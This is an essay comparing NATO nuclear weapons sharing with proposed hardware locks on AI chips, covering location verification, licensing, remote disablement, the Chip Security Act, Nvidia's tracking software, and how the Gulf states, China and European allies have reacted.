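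Canada accepted American warheads under pressure and later gave them up quietly. In the late 1950s John Diefenbaker's government agreed to take Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles, which were useless without nuclear warheads, and to give its forces in Europe a nuclear role. It then put off accepting the warheads because ministers disagreed about them. In January 1963 Norstad told reporters in Ottawa that Canada would not meet its commitments without the warheads, and the State Department publicly contradicted Diefenbaker's account of the negotiations. His defence minister resigned on 4 February, and the government fell the next day. Pearson won the election in April after promising to honour the commitments, and the first warheads arrived on 31 December.

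Later Canadian governments gave up the country's nuclear tasks in Europe and retired the Bomarcs by 1972. The last warheads, on rockets for Canada's interceptors, left the country in 1984 as aircraft without a nuclear role replaced those interceptors. Canada and the United States continued to defend North American airspace together.

Greece's hosting ended in much the same way in 2001, when the United States removed its bombs as Greece was retiring the aircraft that carried them. Bell still counts Greece as a participant because of its reserve role, so a country can stop hosting without leaving the mission. The last American bombs in Britain, which were for American aircraft, left by about 2007, and Britain kept its own nuclear-armed submarines.

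Public campaigns for withdrawal were less successful. In October 2009 a new German coalition promised to seek the removal of the American weapons in consultation with its allies. In February 2010 several former Belgian leaders, including Guy Verhofstadt and Willy Claes, called for the bombs to be removed from Europe. The foreign ministers of Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Norway then asked NATO to discuss its nuclear policy. In November 2010 NATO declared that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons existed, and in 2012 its members endorsed the existing arrangements. Germany and Belgium could have refused to keep hosting the weapons, but neither wanted to act alone.

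Canada and Greece gave up their nuclear roles when their equipment wore out and their governments did not pay for replacements that could carry nuclear weapons. This was easier than asking the alliance to change its policy, because neither government had to announce a break with it. Germany faced the same choice over its ageing Tornado aircraft and decided in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to buy American F-35s and keep its nuclear role.

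Refusals can end too, as Canada's did in 1963. Norway's prime minister repeated his country's refusal in March 2026, while senior Danish and Swedish defence officials were reportedly open to hosting nuclear weapons (*NATO nation says it will not host nukes*, an unsigned 2026 Torre News report).

### Which explanation fits which country

The explanation that allies accepted the weapons for protection fits West Germany and Turkey best. Both were badly exposed to Soviet attack, and both valued American weapons as a tie to the United States. Protection cannot explain why Norway, equally close to the Soviet Union, refused the weapons, or why Belgium accepted them.

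The cost of a national bomb does not explain the choice made in any of the eight cases. France paid it, West Germany could have, and Norway and Denmark did not want a bomb at any price. American pressure helped close off West Germany's nuclear options and bring down a Canadian government that was refusing warheads. But France kept refusing despite whatever pressure Washington applied, and there is little sign that Norway or Denmark suffered for refusing.

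The desire for influence fits Italy, which bargained for a veto, and best explains why Belgium and the Netherlands still host American nuclear weapons. The evidence from Turkey is mixed, since it values its rank in NATO but could not stop Washington from trading away the Jupiter missiles. Hosting also did not make Turkey content to leave nuclear weapons to others. In 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he could not accept that some countries had nuclear missiles while Turkey was not allowed them.

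None of these explanations accounts well for the difference between Britain and France. Both wanted to remain great powers. Britain thought it could do so by staying close to Washington, and the United States rewarded that choice with help from 1958. De Gaulle thought such closeness would end France's independence. In *Introduction*, Badalassi and Gloriant trace the different nuclear paths of France and West Germany to the Second World War and the division of Europe. France could claim to be a victor with a right to the bomb, while West Germany needed its neighbours' trust before it could have an army.

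Several of these judgements could change with better records. Minutes of West German discussions in 1957 might show whether Adenauer's ministers wanted the weapons mainly to keep American troops in the country or as a step towards controlling nuclear weapons themselves. Turkish papers on the Jupiters could clarify how much Turkey wanted the missiles for protection and how much for status. For France, the most useful documents would be records of de Gaulle's private discussions between the Nassau offer and his press conference, which might show whether he ever seriously considered Polaris. Researchers may wait a long time for those, since French law severely restricts access to records on nuclear weapons.

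The best evidence on Norway and Denmark would probably be in American files. If Norstad's planners badly wanted storage sites there and Washington let the matter drop, the two countries resisted real pressure. If the planners already had all the sites they needed in West Germany, the refusals did little harm to American plans and are weaker evidence of what would happen if an indispensable host refused.

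## Proposed locks on AI chips and how governments have reacted

Most governments that want advanced AI depend on chips from a few foreign companies, much as most NATO allies depended on the United States for nuclear weapons. The US government already decides which countries may buy the best American-designed chips, and some researchers and legislators want it, or some other key holder, to keep some control after the sale. No AI chip on the market is known to contain a lock that a government can operate, so governments have only had proposals, suspicions and comparable cases to react to.

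### Why AI chips are a point of control

Companies that build the most capable AI models often use more than 100,000 specialised chips and spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Anyone can copy data or software, but not a chip. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that TSMC needs. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars. The data centres that house them are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

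The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. But American officials cannot learn from an export licence where a chip goes after it is shipped. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

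Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get an American licence if they supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A chip lock would go further than any of these rules, because the key holder could withdraw permission to use a chip after it had arrived.

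### Four degrees of control

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. The ratings rest on published work and take the more cautious view where sources disagree, so chipmakers may be further along than they suggest. Four of the main proposals compare as follows:

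| Proposal | Who might hold the key | What the owner loses if the key holder refuses release | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Nobody, though a manufacturer or government learns where the chip is | Nothing directly | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Operating licence | A regulator or the manufacturer | Most or all of the chip's performance when the licence expires | Needs research if the hardware enforces it |
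| Remote disablement | Probably the exporting government | Use of the chip, perhaps very quickly | Needs research; politically speculative |
| Flexible guarantees | Possibly a group of states | Whatever the rules forbid, up to all use | Needs research; joint control is speculative |

Location verification can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip returns a reply that only it should be able to produce. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after time *t* means that the chip is no farther away than

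*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after two thousandths of a second puts the chip within 300 kilometres, and replies to several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to identify the country but not the building.

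An operating licence would be a true lock, because the chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid digital licence, which the key holder would have to renew. In one scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, a chip would fall to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

A more drastic design would spread thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. But nobody has shown a working version that could withstand a determined government. Ansari lists hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still need research. One estimate is that a related mechanism, which would count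 a chip's calculations, would take eighteen months to four years to develop, with four more years needed before enough of the new chips were in use.

Like a PAL, a licence would give the key holder negative control. A host country lost little in peacetime if Washington withheld the PAL code, because the bombs were not in use. Data centres work every day, so a country that ran its hospitals or tax office on licensed chips would notice a missed renewal at once, even if the cause was a broken connection or an administrative mistake.

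Remote disablement overlaps with licensing, since the key holder could disable a chip by not renewing its licence. The key holder has more power if licences are short or can be cancelled early. Some designs would disable a chip if it could not prove that it was in a permitted country. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states would not let one government hold such power over them.

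Flexible guarantees are meant to meet this objection. A second processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, would monitor the instructions and data passing in and out and enforce rules that its controllers could update. It might allow ordinary work but block an unusually large training run, or record how much computing a company had used for an inspector to check. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect that high physical security could take several years. They suggest that a licence might need approval from all or most of a chosen group of governments.

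The voting rule would matter to a chip's owner as much as the group's membership. Suppose five governments hold the key and must act unanimously. Any one of them could stop the chip if the vote is to renew its licence, or keep it running if the vote is to disable it. A buyer with a friend in the group would much prefer that disabling the chip require unanimity. Ansari mentions both approaches but finds no detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips, and no prototype of joint approval for training runs. Nobody has settled who would belong to the group or what would happen if a member did not answer. NATO's planners never solved a similar problem with the multilateral force.

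### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering only the mildest of these controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, aims to reveal whether exported AI chips have reached countries where American law forbids them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical blog post by a writer without legal training, quotes the main provisions. Within a year of enactment, the commerce secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

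The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, hardware or regular audits at the customer's site, so it need not be in the chip. The requirement is to find out where chips are, and a company could meet it without a kill switch, a device that lets someone else shut the chip down. The original bill did ask the department to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work, which helps explain why opponents linked it with kill switches, but it did not order anyone to build one.

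The committee's requirement would apply to chips exported to any foreign country, including Germany and Japan as well as Malaysia, but not to chips that stay in the United States. Kennedy's order for PALs, by contrast, also covered American forces' weapons.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but the company's later decision to require location software makes his account easy to believe.

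On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". By 5 December the measure was close to passing.

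### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The software uses server information and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

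On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are newer companies that buy AI chips and rent out their computing power. Nvidia gave no starting date. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitored more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also keep inspecting customers' sites. Within a year, Nvidia had gone from presenting the software as a convenience to requiring it for some foreign customers.

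Nvidia can pressure these customers without a lock. According to Faisal's summary of a report in The Information, it now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. A company that refused to run the software would keep the chips it has but might not get the next generation. Washington had the same slow-acting power over Britain's Polaris force.

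Some sellers are ready to accept the terms. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that if a promise to use the software helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". He has a commercial interest in selling chips and does not speak for Malaysia, but his answer shows how scarcity can make monitoring acceptable.

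### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted extensive American conditions to get large numbers of chips. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced plans for a huge AI data centre complex in Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department said American companies would operate its data centres. The Emirates also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones, to guard against chips being diverted, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

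In November 2025 the department authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. It made approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not describe these requirements or mention a lock in the chips. G42 had already decided to reduce its ties to China. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* in December 2023.

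American operators in Abu Dhabi would have a role somewhat like that of the American custodians at nuclear storage sites. They could refuse service to a customer, and Washington could order them to do so. Ansari classes this kind of control as already deployable because cloud companies routinely suspend accounts. A chip lock would add less American control over a buyer that lets an American company run its data centre than over one that runs its own. The Emirati and Saudi governments have shown that they will accept a good deal of foreign control, but not yet that they would accept a chip lock.

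### China and the H20

China reacted to the possibility of a lock before any law required one. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip for the Chinese market, to comply with American export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again in July. On 23 July the White House published an AI plan that proposed exploring location verification for advanced chips.

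Eight days later, on 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back door" risks in the H20 chip and hand over supporting documents. A back door is a hidden way into a device. The regulator cited American legislators' demands for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia's chips were mature. It did not name the experts or publish evidence of a back door in the H20. The next day, a commentary in the Communist Party's *People's Daily* demanded "convincing security proofs".

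Nvidia immediately denied the allegation. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, went further, writing publicly that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He was responding both to Chinese officials who suspected the chips had a kill switch and to Americans who wanted them to have one. Later that month Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

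The suspicion may have been sincere, since Chinese officials could read the American proposals. It also suited the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. No public evidence shows which motive mattered more. Either way, American talk of future locks damaged confidence in a chip that has not been shown to contain one.

Beijing's objections to the Chip Security Act itself have been more general. In July 2026, after reports that the Senate would add it and the two other bills to the defence bill, the Chinese embassy in Washington told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the statement at length. In it, the embassy complained about damage to supply chains and did not single out tracking or shutdown.

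### Objections to being tracked

A location check does not stop a chip from working, so objections to it mainly concern what it reveals and to whom. Fleet Intelligence can support audits by the American government, and a foreign company may not want a rival power to know where its computers are or how many it has. O'Gara and colleagues warn that hardware controls in general could help governments increase surveillance and, if carelessly designed, could expose trade secrets.

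Secrecy makes this worse. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI-chip servers they thought might end up in China. Buyers who learn of one hidden tracker have reason to suspect others, even if the authorities used trackers only in particular investigations.

Rudometkin complained instead that the new American licensing rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", because customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of scrutiny. Tracking every exported chip would be less insulting to Malaysia than tracking only chips sent to Southeast Asia, though it would bring more countries into the dispute. A check that reported only which country a chip was in, or an audit by an inspector the buyer trusted, would probably satisfy many of those whose only objection is to tracking, but neither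 would reassure a government that feared losing the use of its chips.

### The F-35 and the fear of being switched off

That fear became a public controversy in Europe after President Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing some intelligence with it in March 2025. European politicians and commentators began to ask whether the United States could also disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to its allies. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence company, told the newspaper *Bild* that a kill switch was more than a rumour, but he gave no proof and pointed out that Washington could more easily restrict the system that pilots use to plan missions.

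The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. General Frederik Vansina, the Belgian chief of defence, said the F-35 was "not a remote-controlled aircraft". Nobody has produced public evidence to contradict them. But most buyers cannot inspect all of the aircraft's software, so they have to take part of the assurance on trust.

The allies' dependence on American support is much better established. The F-35 needs spare parts from a shared international pool, software updates, and regularly revised files that help it recognise enemy radars. American facilities prepare, or help to prepare, most of these files. If Washington withdrew this support, the aircraft would still fly at first but would become harder to maintain and less likely to survive against modern air defences. The United States could therefore degrade an ally's fleet over weeks or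 months without a switch, though the ally would have some time to respond.

Governments drew different conclusions. Portugal's defence minister, Nuno Melo, said that his country had to consider the "predictability of our allies" when replacing its old fighters. Rasmus Jarlov, who chaired the Danish parliament's defence committee, regretted his part in choosing the F-35 and called buying American weapons "a security risk that we can not run". Despite fears of American control, Denmark decided in October 2025 to buy sixteen more F-35s, because it already had the aircraft, bases and trained crews, and Europe offered no stealth fighter to replace them.

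Europeans have had similar worries about software. In April 2025, Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, though it could lose such a case. The next month, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped providing services to the court itself. The court later decided to move to German-backed office software.

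At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, President Macron said that Europe did not want to be a "vassal" of American or Chinese technology companies. The European Commission had announced €20 billion that February for several very large AI data centres, each with about 100,000 advanced chips. These would reduce Europe's reliance on American cloud companies but not on American chip designs. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern".

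Chip locks could therefore leave Europe dependent on the United States even in data centres it runs itself. A French-run data centre in France would not need an account with an American cloud company, but an American key holder could still cut it off if its chips had locks. European governments have said far more about foreign clouds than about chip locks, perhaps because no such lock yet exists.

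### Security flaws that a lock might add

Even a buyer that fully trusted the key holder could object that someone else might obtain the key. Reber made this argument in August 2025, calling back doors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that would have let the government read users' messages with keys it held. Researchers found flaws in the chip, foreign customers had little reason to want it, and the government abandoned it.

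Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since its foreign customers would rather buy chips that nobody else can stop, but the argument does not depend on Nvidia's motives. If one key could disable chips in thousands of data centres, a thief or a careless official could cause damage on a scale that no single stolen PAL code could have. Shorter licences would let the key holder stop the chips sooner, but would also make the chips' owner more vulnerable if the licensing system failed.

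The objection is weaker against location verification, which need not include any power to stop the chip. Even without a lock, the H100 carries secret keys that Nvidia fixes in the chip during manufacture, and it checks that its basic software has a valid signature before starting. Owners already trust Nvidia to protect its signing keys and not to misuse them. With a government lock, they would also have to trust officials, possibly foreign ones, who had the authority to refuse permission.

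Ansari argues that locks for international agreements should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspections do, because perfect protection against a determined state is unrealistic. This would reassure the other parties that they could detect cheating. Chip owners need a different assurance, that nobody can misuse the lock against them, and the designs give less detail on how to provide it.

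## What could persuade states to accept locked AI chips

No government has yet had to decide whether to buy AI chips that someone else can lock, so nobody knows how much assurance buyers would demand that the locks won't be misused. Writers on the subject make three predictions: states may accept locks that the supplier controls because they need the chips, they may accept only locks that they help to control, or the most capable of them may refuse and build their own chips. NATO's history has a rough parallel for each. West Germany accepted American locks, the allies tried and failed to design a nuclear-armed fleet they would control together, and France built its own bomb.

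### Three predictions

States might accept supplier-held locks first of all because few of them have a choice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent. Governments elsewhere have to buy chips, rent them or go without. If every good chip on sale has a lock, most governments will probably buy anyway, and tell themselves that the lock does no harm while nobody uses it.

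*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a bargain of this sort and takes its name from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most states. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and keep high-risk systems from outsiders. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. O'Keefe also calls for procedures to restrain the group's strongest members. The plan relies mainly on export controls and treats locks in the chips as more speculative. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went further, proposing chips that switch themselves off or slow down outside permitted areas.

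Flexible guarantees are a scheme in which a second processor enforces rules on an AI chip. Its designers expect that locks between countries will need joint control. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the second processor accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed governments have signed them cryptographically. Anyone could inspect the design, and the chip would send out no information without its owner's knowledge. De Gaulle doubted that an American promise could outlast the government that made it. A chip that could not accept new rules without a buyer's signature would give that buyer a stronger assurance than a promise. If the lock also covered rivals' chips, it would assure the buyer that they were keeping the same rules.

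In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think a lock improvised from existing commercial parts would become unacceptable between countries in the long run. Suspicious governments would worry about hidden weaknesses, with some reason, since people have long speculated that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes a similar view from the buyer's side and favours hardware safeguards under a body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

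Critics of American control predict that states would refuse locked chips. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, calls the combination of tracking and remote shut-off "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America". The United States would have that power only while American companies dominated chip design, and Kellerman notes that China is already working to end their dominance. Locks would give China and other countries another reason to do so. On this view, the countries that the United States most wants to restrain are the ones best able to refuse, so the locks would end up on the chips of countries that posed little danger.

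All three predictions could be right about different countries, depending on what the key holder can offer each country and what else that country can buy.

### Five inducements

Host governments took American nuclear weapons largely for protection. The nearest counterpart for AI would be a promise that the leading country will not use its lead against the buyer. Aarne and Petrie discuss "sovereignty guarantees", under which a state would prove that its AI work did not threaten other countries or undermine their nuclear deterrents. They concede that this would be extremely hard to verify. American custody also reassured hosts because the custodian beside a bomb in West Germany would have been in as much danger as they were. A chip lock lacks this reassurance, since an official who renews licences from Washington would be in no danger if the buyer were attacked.

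Small allies that used American warheads also saved the cost of a bomb programme, and a country that imports AI chips saves the cost of a chip industry. Kellerman reports that the European Union's Chips Act commits €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but that Europe is on course for only 11.7 per cent. A country saves this money by importing any chips, locked or not, so the savings are a reason to accept the lock only if unlocked chips are unavailable or cost more. O'Keefe's proposal includes subsidised access to AI models and cash, which could work as a discount for accepting conditions.

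Access to better chips is probably the most persuasive offer at the moment. Nuclear sharing gave allies weapons that they could not make themselves, and a supplier could likewise give states earlier access to the best chips if they accept locks. This offer works only while chips are scarce and the supplier keeps its technical lead. Chips also age quickly, so buyers can reconsider their supplier every few years. A NATO host that had built bases and trained crews had fewer occasions to reconsider.

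Italy bargained for a consent clause, and other allies settled for a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group. A chip buyer might similarly get a vote on the rules for using the lock, or a place on a body that advises the key holder. O'Keefe wants the countries that receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what those benefits should be. But a say in peacetime may be worth little in a crisis. Turkey had a dual key to its Jupiter missiles, and Washington still promised to remove them without asking Turkey.

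Kennedy was prepared to threaten to withdraw American troops from West Germany. Washington can now refuse export licences, and Nvidia can give a customer's chips to someone else. These two sources of pressure are partly connected. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was working with Congress and the Trump administration to protect the American advantage in AI, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026). A buyer that feared the American government would therefore gain little if the manufacturer held the key instead.

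Pressure also encourages evasion. Buyers can get AI chips on the black market, an option West Germany did not have for nuclear warheads. Kellerman cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Gomes describes an American criminal case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push buyers towards smugglers and suppliers outside Western rules.

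### A worked example

A simple inequality helps to compare these inducements. A state should accept locked chips if

*Q* + *B* − *pD* > *q*,

where *Q* is the value of a year's use of the locked chips and *q* is the value of the best unlocked alternative. *B* stands for side benefits such as subsidies or a vote on the rules. The chance of an unwanted shut-off in a given year is *p*, and *D* is the damage it would do. The highest risk the state should tolerate is therefore (*Q* + *B* − *q*) / *D*.

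Suppose, for illustration, that *Q* is 100, *B* is zero and *D* is 400. A state whose best alternative is worth 30 should accept any risk below 17.5 per cent a year. If its best alternative is worth 80, the limit falls to 5 per cent. A better rival chip therefore lowers the risk the state should accept, even if its trust in the key holder has not changed.

The key holder has other ways to persuade the state with the better alternative. Side benefits worth 12 would raise that state's limit from 5 to 8 per cent. Halving the damage instead would raise it to 10 per cent, and the state could reduce some of the damage itself by keeping a reserve of unlocked chips for hospitals and other essential services.

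Unlocked chips also carry a political risk, because the supplier can refuse to sell more of them. A buyer should therefore count only the risk that the lock adds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a serious quarrel with the supplier. In a quarrel, the buyer would lose 100 if its chips were unlocked, because future deliveries would stop, and 400 if they were locked, because it would lose the use of them at once. The expected loss each year is 5 without the lock and 20 with it, so the lock adds 15.

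The lock may also make a cut-off more likely. A government might withhold a licence over a quarrel too small to justify an embargo, which takes time to organise and hurts the supplier's own companies. An official can withhold a licence in an afternoon and restore it the next day. Theft and clerical errors add to the risk.

No government can estimate *p* precisely, and averages may mislead it because a deliberate shut-off would probably come during a crisis, when the buyer needed its computers most. A cautious government might treat *p* as unknowable, as de Gaulle treated future American policy.

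### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons and AI chips differ most in how people use them. AI chips earn money every day, so both *Q* and *D* are large from the day the chips arrive. O'Keefe makes a similar point about enriched uranium, which has far fewer harmless uses than AI chips do. The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for a lock that stopped only very large training runs, because most owners of such chips, like the host of a locked bomb, would never notice the lock in normal times.

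The hosts were also allies of the key holder and shared its main enemy. A government that buys locked chips from a rival has to expect that the rival might use the lock against it. The United States never offered the Soviet Union a locked bomb, so nuclear sharing gives some evidence about how Germany or Japan might respond to locked chips, but very little about how China would.

PALs did not restrain the United States, even when fitted to its own weapons, because the American government held the codes. A chip lock that only the United States controlled would not restrain it either. An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would need locks that also restrained the leading country, and NATO offers no successful precedent for such locks.

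Timing also affects how easily a state can refuse a lock. NATO hosts already had a nuclear role to lose when the PALs arrived, whereas a government choosing chips today can consider the lock before it buys. But some owners might face a lock only after they depend on the chips, as some neoclouds will with Nvidia's location software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of the flexible guarantee in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Owners would struggle to refuse it if refusing meant losing updates or new deliveries.

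### Three kinds of buyer

The following numbers are also invented, and only illustrate how the reasoning differs between countries. *D* counts the damage that the lock adds.

| Buyer | *Q* | *B* | *q* | *D* | Highest tolerable yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close American ally | 100 | 10 | 40 | 500 | 14% |
| Gulf state | 100 | 20 | 40 | 320 | 25% |
| China | 60 | −10 | 50 | 600 | None |

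A close ally such as Germany or the Netherlands would have few good alternatives if all new American chips had locks. It could keep running its old chips, but they would fall further behind the new ones each year. It would also have a great deal to lose from a shut-off, because its government and companies would depend on the locked chips. Quarrels over the F-35 and American cloud services have made a shut-off easier to imagine.

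Allies also have some bargaining power. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, and many essential parts of that chain are outside the United States. The Dutch government, for example, could restrict exports of ASML's machines. Italy's storage sites gave it similar leverage when it asked for a consent clause in 1961. But retaliation would take months to hurt the United States and would also damage other allies, while a shut-off could stop a data centre within hours. The threat of retaliation might make Washington less likely to use the lock, but it would not limit the damage if Washington did.

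An ally in this position would probably accept an American lock if it got a written promise that nobody would use the lock without the ally's consent. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, as it did with Italy, and the ally would have to decide whether a promise with that exception was worth having.

In the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, a lock adds less to American control wherever an American company already runs the data centre. The side benefits are also larger for these states, because the chips come with a closer relationship with Washington. The Emirati promise to pay for data centres in the United States resembles West Germany's purchases of American arms to offset the cost of American troops.

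The Gulf states have poor alternatives for now. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, can barely supply China. But American conditions can make American chips less valuable. The November 2026 rule does this for any Gulf operator that hoped to rent computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. If Washington keeps adding conditions, *Q* will fall, and a Gulf government might look elsewhere even if it never worried about a shut-off.

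### China's alternative

Chinese chips are still far behind American ones. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study from Epoch AI, uses satellite pictures to estimate the computing power of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The researchers used the cooling equipment outside the buildings to work out how much electricity the site could use, then estimated the number and type of chips. They put its computing power at about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That probably makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The researchers expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

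The gap in production is wider still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI study, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Its best chip has roughly one seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300. Huawei would therefore produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei also seems unable to close the gap quickly by making more chips. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), a report from late November, quotes an analyst who said that SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, was running at 98 per cent of capacity and that DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year.

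China's government has been rationing American chips, although these figures alone suggest it should be eager for them. Washington decided in 2026 to allow sales of the H200, a fairly powerful older chip, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). By mid-July only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, an American commerce official told Congress (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

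In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, although Chinese technology companies wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributed Beijing's refusal to reluctance to rely more on American technology. American conditions had also slowed sales. Beijing held back the H200 even though nobody has shown that it contains a lock.

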